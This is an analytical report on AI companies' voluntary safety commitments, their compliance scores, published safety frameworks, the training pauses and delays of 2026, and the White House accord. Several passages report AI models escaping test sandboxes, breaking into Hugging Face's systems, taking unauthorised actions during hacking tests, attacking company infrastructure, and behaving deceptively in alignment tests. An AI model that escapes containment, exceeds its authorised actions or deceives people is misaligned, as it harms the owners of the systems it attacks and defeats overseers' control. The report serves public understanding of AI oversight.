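| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find flaws) | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The paper's headline figure for security is 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Its detailed tables show ten zeros and a figure of 23%, which still puts security last. The difference is due to Palantir, a data-analysis company that scores zero in the text but has full marks in the tables.

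### What the scores leave out

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. But only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, since describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each security indicator, at least one company had publicly met it, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

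Some scores are too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling them, and Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80% to 77%. All sixteen companies also got a point for belonging to a government consortium, whether or not they shared anything about risks there. Companies also got credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material.

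Some of the commitments hardly apply to the companies that signed them. For example, a promise to guard model weights means little for a company that mostly uses other companies' models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so their average is more relevant to a race between frontier developers.

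We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. A company that met 20 of the 30 indicators before it signed and meets 22 now would score 73%, but the commitments could explain at most two of those 22.

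### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because a company has either published one or not. Sixteen companies originally made the promise, and four more joined later. The original sixteen had until the French summit in February 2025 to publish. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog, announced that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). This standard is demanding, since a company could publish on time and still fail because of what its framework left out.

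By December 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, and Zhang and colleagues count the other eight as having broken their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the eight as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Counting IBM and Samsung as having published would raise the publication rate from 60% to 70%.

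More recent evidence covers only some of the eight. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for such a framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but around the start of December 2026 it published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax did sign, but it has not published the framework it promised. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, also reports that MiniMax kept some capabilities of its new M4 model out of the public version after finding that M4 could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure.

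A company may also publish a framework without following it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answers to a survey.

### Disputed safeguards and missing reports

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for hacking ability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

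OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report released with the model. It may well be right about what it originally meant, but it resolved the ambiguity itself, in its own favour, when it already had a model to release.

The next dispute was about missing assessments. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which California law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, to GPT-5.6 in July or to GPT-6 Astra in September.

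OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It pointed to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and to its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. OpenAI did assess the models under that framework, but according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The omission is awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet.

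Meta also promises in its current framework to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave, including whether the model should accept being shut down. The Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for Meta's Muse Spark by June 2026. Whether Meta has broken this promise depends on how long it gave itself to publish the specification.

Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. The companies include MiniMax and Z.ai, which both signed the Seoul commitments.

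However, the 3.6% figure is not a compliance rate, because most of the nine companies never signed in Seoul, the count starts three years before the summit, and a minor release counts as much as a flagship model. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules require many public-facing models to pass a security assessment before release, and that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without disclosing the results. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release, but outsiders can't tell from their publications how many have done so.

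The Midas Project concludes that companies seem to break commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its cases fit that conclusion, but the project looks for violations, so it would not include a company that quietly postponed a launch to finish its safety tests. The cases therefore can't show how often companies break their commitments.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

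| Company | Overall grade | Average (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | D |
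| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

These grades measure safety practices in general, so a company can get a low grade without breaking a promise. For example, the indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute also can't check most of what companies report about themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take the top three places both here and in Wang and colleagues' scores, with Meta further down. Both rankings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, which makes their agreement less significant.

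The reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI said that its outside tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Its rivals may have the same weakness, but none of them disclosed how their outside testing related to internal use.

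The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Weakening or abandoning pledges also makes compliance scores harder to interpret, because a company that keeps eight of its ten promises can raise its score from 80% to 100% by withdrawing the other two, without changing its behaviour.

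### Which promises companies keep

Companies might keep easy promises and neglect those that take time or require them to reveal secrets. Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough check of this. Limiting the check to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum makes sense because they all develop advanced models and the commitments fit them reasonably well.

| What the company promised to do | Members credited, out of 6 |
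|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 6 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 6 |
| Red-team its models internally | 6 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Use outside red-teamers | 4 |
| Keep the weights in a secure environment | 4 |
| Publish the results of adversarial tests | 3 |
| Limit staff access to the weights | 3 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitment names | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
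| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies seem mostly to keep the commitments that also help them sell or protect their products. The amount of work involved only partly explains which ones they keep. Reporting what a model can do takes little work, and it also advertises the model. But internal red-teaming takes skilled people a lot of time, and all six companies do it, probably because they want to find flaws before their customers do. Explaining AI to the public should take fairly little work, yet none of the six got credit for it.

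The companies score poorly on insider threats and on sharing information with government, but these scores are harder to judge because the companies could be doing this work without publishing it. Public reporting is a fairer test, because a company that promised to publish something and didn't has broken its promise. All sixteen signatories reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations and only five published adversarial test results. Part of this gap exists because some of the sixteen had no very dangerous models to evaluate. Among the six forum members, the gap is small for safety evaluations but larger for adversarial tests.

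The data modestly support the idea that companies keep promises when it suits them, and more weakly support the idea that they avoid revealing secrets. With six companies and yes-or-no scores, one different judgement can noticeably change a result. Companies' scores can also improve. At the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had earned the point for sharing information with government, through their testing agreements. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed similar agreements by May 2026, so four of the sixteen companies would probably earn it now.

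The White House commitments do not include a promise to stop developing or releasing a model, so a perfect score on them would not be evidence that a company had held back.

### How voluntary practices became law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that the commitments were also meant to prepare for regulation. Under the White House text, they were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. If a few companies work out how to write a safety framework, lawmakers can require one from every company, including those that broke their commitments.

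GovAI found that the companies' frameworks laid a foundation for later laws. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the European rules, treats the code's "safety and security frameworks" as another name for the companies' existing policies, and calls the model reports the code requires "basically system cards". Regulators would have had a much harder time inventing these documents from nothing.

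But it is hard to know whether the laws would have passed without the voluntary commitments. The commitments might have made legislation easier by giving lawmakers a tested approach, or they might have delayed it by making the problem look less urgent. The laws now seem to influence companies' commitments too. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached.

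Lawmakers have also copied some of the weaknesses. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that California's law leaves it "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are", as long as they then follow them. A company that breaks its own rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives OpenAI a stronger reason to publish its missing risk tiers than a voluntary promise did. If the law allows, OpenAI could instead comply by removing the tiers from its framework.

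## Whether test results and promises have slowed development

Between February and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models, paused training and put off a new training run, and they gave public reasons for doing so. These events are more useful evidence than compliance scores, which can't show whether anyone slowed down.

Some of these delays might have happened at any company with a faulty product. A delay is good evidence of restraint in a race if it meets four conditions:

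1. The developer gave something up, such as revenue, staff time or part of its lead.
2. The delay lasted longer than ordinary engineering required, since every software company stops to fix a serious fault.
3. It slowed the development of more capable models as well as their release.
4. It continued while rivals kept advancing.

This is a strict standard, and a delay that fails it may still protect the public. The condition about ordinary engineering is the hardest for outsiders to check.

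| Case (2026) | Prompted by | Gave something up | Beyond ordinary engineering | Slowed development | Rivals kept advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos, February to June | Tests | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August | An incident and a test | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | Incidents | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Mostly |
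| OpenAI pauses training again, September to October | An incident | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Tests | Yes | Unclear | Little | Yes |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run, November | No single event | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, November | No single event | Little | Yes | Slightly | Too early to tell |

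Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run comes closest to meeting all four conditions, although the evidence for it is mostly Anthropic's own word.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic restricted access because its own tests showed how well the model could hack, and it used the time to build stronger safeguards.

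Amodei wrote in October, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He gave no figure, but a Chinese model provides a rough comparison. Anthropic said that same month that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had first had Mythos about eight months earlier and had kept it from most customers for half of that time. American rivals were probably less than eight months behind, in which case the restriction used up more than half of Anthropic's lead over them.

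The restriction applied to customers, though, and probably had little effect on research. Anthropic lost sales, which help pay for computing power, but its own staff could go on using Mythos to build the next model. By mid-July the company already had its stronger, unreleased Model 2. (The shutdown of Mythos 5 in June doesn't count as restraint, because the government ordered it.)

### OpenAI's Astra finding

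In July OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately paused every workload on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it checked each one before letting it resume.

A test result soon gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming Astra model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which it published the next day. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release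 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

This is the best example so far of an if-then commitment slowing development. A test suggested that a model might have crossed a threshold, and OpenAI stopped some of its research before releasing anything. California law also gave the commitment some legal force, though the penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size.

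It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the test caused. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra result, while *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the two-week pause to the break-in alone. Much of the delay came from moving work onto better-isolated computers, which most companies would do after their software broke into another firm.

OpenAI's decision to delay its largest run is stronger evidence of restraint. The company went beyond fixing a fault and was using the time for smaller runs and tests, to gather more evidence that its models would behave as intended. However, it gave no date for starting the largest run. OpenAI declared its safeguards for Astra sufficient for release 25 days after suspecting that the model was Critical.

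### The pauses that followed incidents

Anthropic slowed some of its training at about the same time but did not disclose this until 1 September. Its models had taken unauthorised actions on real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then went several weeks without training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. Most of this training had resumed by September. Anthropic said it had needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems where it runs models.

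Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April, and gave some pretraining researchers security tasks. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. This clearly slowed the company's work, but it seems to have mostly affected its products rather than its next frontier model.

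One of the incidents happened during a test in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions it was not authorised to take. A government evaluation therefore contributed to a pause in training, but because of an accident during the test rather than a high score. The incidents also led Anthropic to suspend outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, so outsiders learned less about those models for a while.

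Despite OpenAI's August repairs, its agents escaped from a secure sandbox again on the weekend of 19 September, and the company paused training a second time, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If the pause began in the week after the escape, it lasted between four and five weeks.

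This interruption was longer than the August pause and affected OpenAI's use of its best models as well as their training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already warned that putting more emphasis on safety would have downsides, but said it would be worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Still, OpenAI restarted once it had strengthened its security, as it would also have done if it were simply fixing an engineering problem. Outsiders can't tell whether it waited longer than the repairs required.

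Staff pressure may have contributed to the summer pauses. More than 1,100 employees of four leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the incidents also prompted the letter, and both companies said they paused because of the incidents, so the letter's separate effect is unclear.

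### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second training pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

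This is the clearest case in 2026 of test results stopping a release. The tests were OpenAI's own, and public pressure may have made the decision easier. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow development until safety measures caught up. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to delay the model, because customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions.

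OpenAI released the replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, between a day and two months later than planned, depending on the exact dates. It was capable enough to solve AISI's harder network simulation. OpenAI had therefore refused to release a badly behaved model, which is valuable, but had not limited how capable its models could become. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

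### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its most unusual delay, which did not follow any particular failure. Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was primarily to improve alignment and the security of the company's model weights, and was not a response to a specific security incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

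Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Models already on sale stayed available.

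OpenAI had resumed its own training more than five weeks before the announcement, so Anthropic was delaying development while a close rival continued. Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, which is the main weakness in the evidence. The word "primarily" also means there may have been other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. The six weeks were not yet over in early December.

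Amodei had put himself under some pressure to act. He had signed the employees' letter, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes his November essay as a sequel to a September essay that called for a slowdown. He would have been easy to criticise if he had then started his next big training run on schedule. Public promises may therefore have had an effect, even though none of them required this delay.

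The essay also introduced a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it during that time for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and staff can still use older models for the same research. The wait starts when training ends, and the promise as worded does not mention checkpoints from earlier in the run.

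Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop unilaterally, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that it would take six more generations of models to reach one that nobody could stop. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, because it might take fewer generations and research could continue during each wait.

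### How much the delays were worth

One way to size a delay is to ask how much the technology improves in that time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need only a sixth as much computing power to get the same performance a year later. If growth is steady, efficiency improves by a factor of 6^(*t*/365) in *t* days:

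- For 14 days, 6^(14/365) = 6^0.038 ≈ 1.07.
- For six weeks, 6^(42/365) = 6^0.115 ≈ 1.23.

A developer that stopped completely for two weeks while its rivals continued would need about 7% more computing power to keep up with them. After six weeks, it would need about 23% more.

These figures are upper limits for the algorithmic part of the loss, because no developer stopped completely. During a pretraining delay, researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models, and the chips reserved for the delayed run can do other work. When the run starts, it benefits from what they learned. The 14-day wait prevents even less, since it applies only to the newest model and people can keep using the previous one.

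If three-quarters of normal progress continues during a delay, a 42-day delay loses only 10.5 days of progress, or a factor of about 1.05. The three-quarters share is a guess, but the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Delay | Days | Factor if all progress stops | Factor if three-quarters continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait after each frontier model, or OpenAI's August pause | 14 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
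| OpenAI's second pause, roughly | 30 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, at the minimum | 42 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| The longest delay that "November to January" allows | 91 | 1.56 | 1.12 |

Reassigning staff from frontier work may matter more than delaying a start date, because it slows research that would otherwise continue. The effect of Anthropic's staff transfer depends on how many people remain on frontier work and how much of that work AI models now do.

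Ongoing computing demands can slow development as much as pauses do. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would offset a 20% increase in computing in about 37 days. Monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's computing, so the setback is smaller, but it could still be comparable to a widely reported pause.

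Häggström also overlooks one advantage of a fixed wait. It slows development proportionally more as development speeds up. If a company produces a new frontier model every 91 days, stopping for 14 days after each one makes the cycle about 15% longer. If AI systems shorten the cycle to 14 days, the same wait doubles it. The wait would therefore help most during recursive self-improvement, but only if the company actually stopped for the 14 days and kept the rule when it became expensive.

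### The pace of progress in 2025 and 2026

Capabilities grew very quickly during this period. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

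Rapid progress in a single series of scores does not prove that nobody held back, because it does not show how fast developers would have gone without any restraint. In October 2025 the best agent had one success for every 39 failures, a score of 2.5%. Fable 5.2 had about seven successes for every ten failures, a score of 41%. The ratio of successes to failures grew by about 29% a month on average, and another six weeks at that rate would have brought the score to 50%. So if caution had set Anthropic back six weeks before it released Fable 5.2, the score would have been 41% instead of 50%, and both would look like very rapid progress.

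Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so delaying the pretraining of a later model could not have affected Fable 5.2's score. Any effect of that delay on capabilities will appear in 2027. If a rival sets the next high score, the record of top scores may also not show that one company held back.

The scores do make very large amounts of restraint less plausible. If developers had been going at half speed by this measure for the whole period, then at full speed the ratio would have grown by about 66% a month, and the best agent would now succeed on about 95% of the projects. That is conceivable, but the development delays companies have disclosed add up to weeks, and most came late in the period.

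### Whether 2026 shows voluntary restraint at work

The best argument that test results and promises have slowed development is that the companies began to intervene earlier in the process. In the spring, Anthropic restricted the release of a finished model. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its own training and research, partly because of a test result. In November, Anthropic delayed a pretraining run without waiting for another accident. Nolan reported that after the summer pauses, the pseudonymous commentator Roon had urged the industry to act "proactively" next time. Anthropic's delay fits that description.

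The companies also did this under intense competitive pressure. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and customers could switch to a rival if either company fell behind. These cases are counterexamples to the strongest version of the argument against voluntary regimes, which holds that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI, for example, left its largest planned training run on hold.

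Sceptics can reply that the longest confirmed pause in training followed an accident, and that companies have ordinary reasons to fix systems that attack other people's computers. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to look careful. Nolan describes the two rivals as competing to appear more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intends to stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, argues for limits on superintelligence but calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Häggström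 replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. He and Amodei disagree partly about how likely disaster is and partly about whether one company's delay would prevent it.

Tests and promises have probably delayed development at Anthropic and OpenAI by some weeks, so the sceptics are right that the restraint has been small but wrong if they say there was none. In the clearest cases the tests were the companies' own, and no public evidence links any of these delays to a score from a government test. The companies have not yet faced the hardest case, in which a test predicts a serious danger, no accident has happened, and making the model safe would take many months while a rival catches up.

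Extra time also helps only if a company uses it well. In early September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses as "a good first step" but told Nolan that slowdowns needed to be predictable and verifiable across the whole frontier. He also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, and OpenAI's agents escaped again less than three weeks later.

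## Voluntary agreements among rival companies

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. If all of them slow down by the same amount, each can expect to keep its place, so each loses much less by slowing down. In the summer of 2026, employees and executives of several frontier companies began asking for an arrangement like this, and in September six companies signed a joint commitment at the White House.

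A joint promise removes the fear of being overtaken only if each company can see that the others are keeping it. Suppose companies A and B agree not to use a new model for AI research until 60 days after training ends. If B secretly uses its model from the first day, A may notice nothing until B's next release is surprisingly good, and even then B could attribute the improvement to better ideas or more chips. A can foresee this before it signs, so unless someone it trusts can check how B uses its models, A has almost as much to fear as it would if it paused alone. A trusted observer is enough if each company prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does, as in a stag hunt. The companies also need a penalty if each would gain by cheating even when the other complies, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

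GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a detailed design for a joint pause. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions, ranging from the weakest, in which only public pressure makes developers pause, to the strongest, in which the law requires them to.

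### The employees' statement and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because those tools do not exist. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

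The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Each company has more reason to slow down if it believes the others want to, and a public list of senior names is decent evidence that they do. The list is not a commitment, though, and the signatories who added comments did so in a personal capacity.

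Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once. Sam Altman was moving toward a similar position after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he told a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

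*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out the most specific plan. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown a swarm of AI agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

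His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
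3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China (a later section covers this).

The steps don't have to happen in order, but Amodei calls the first one the key to verifying any promise about pace. An embedded evaluator could be the trusted observer that A needs inside B.

Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. No company has delayed nearly that long on its own. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, so Amodei's estimate implies that unilateral restraint has been much too small.

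*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI and its parent company SpaceX, both responded favourably. Altman went further and pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. These responses did not commit either man's company to a speed limit, which would be the most demanding part of the plan.

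### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The text is about a page long and is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Technology executives had earlier suggested slowing frontier development, but according to the wording in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies promised four layers of controls and audits and made no commitment to slow down.

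| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry | Which tests to run and which results call for action |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work as intended and staff fix any problems | The team's size, its access and how fast fixes must come |
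| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire, what to show them and whether to publish anything |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems get fixed | Whether a problem is bad enough to delay a model |

The first layer is the most ambitious, because it covers training as well as release. It also commits companies to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Outsiders could tell if a company broke that promise, at least if the victim noticed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

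The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended", not whether the model is safe. If a company intends its filter to stop 60% of dangerous requests and it does, the auditor could pass it without asking whether 60% is enough.

The accord has no deadline for any layer, no capability threshold, and no penalty for a company that does nothing. It gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. A board committee could stop one, but directors already had that power before the accord. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

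The accord's most important omission for constraining a race is that it gives rivals no information about each other. Auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and the companies did not agree to share the results with one another. Google can't use the accord to find out whether xAI has a working control team, so it has no more reason to trust xAI than before. The accord includes a version of the first step in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which companies test their models, but none of the steps in which companies pause.

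*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already put several of the practices in place. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success in its own right. Nvidia's signature is a little odd, because the company sells the chips that the other signatories compete to buy and would probably lose money if they all slowed down.

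The accord may still do some good inside the companies. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts can hold directors liable for consciously ignoring serious warnings. Such cases are hard to win, but a director who has received an auditor's written report can no longer claim that the board wasn't told. This helps most at companies that previously had weak oversight.

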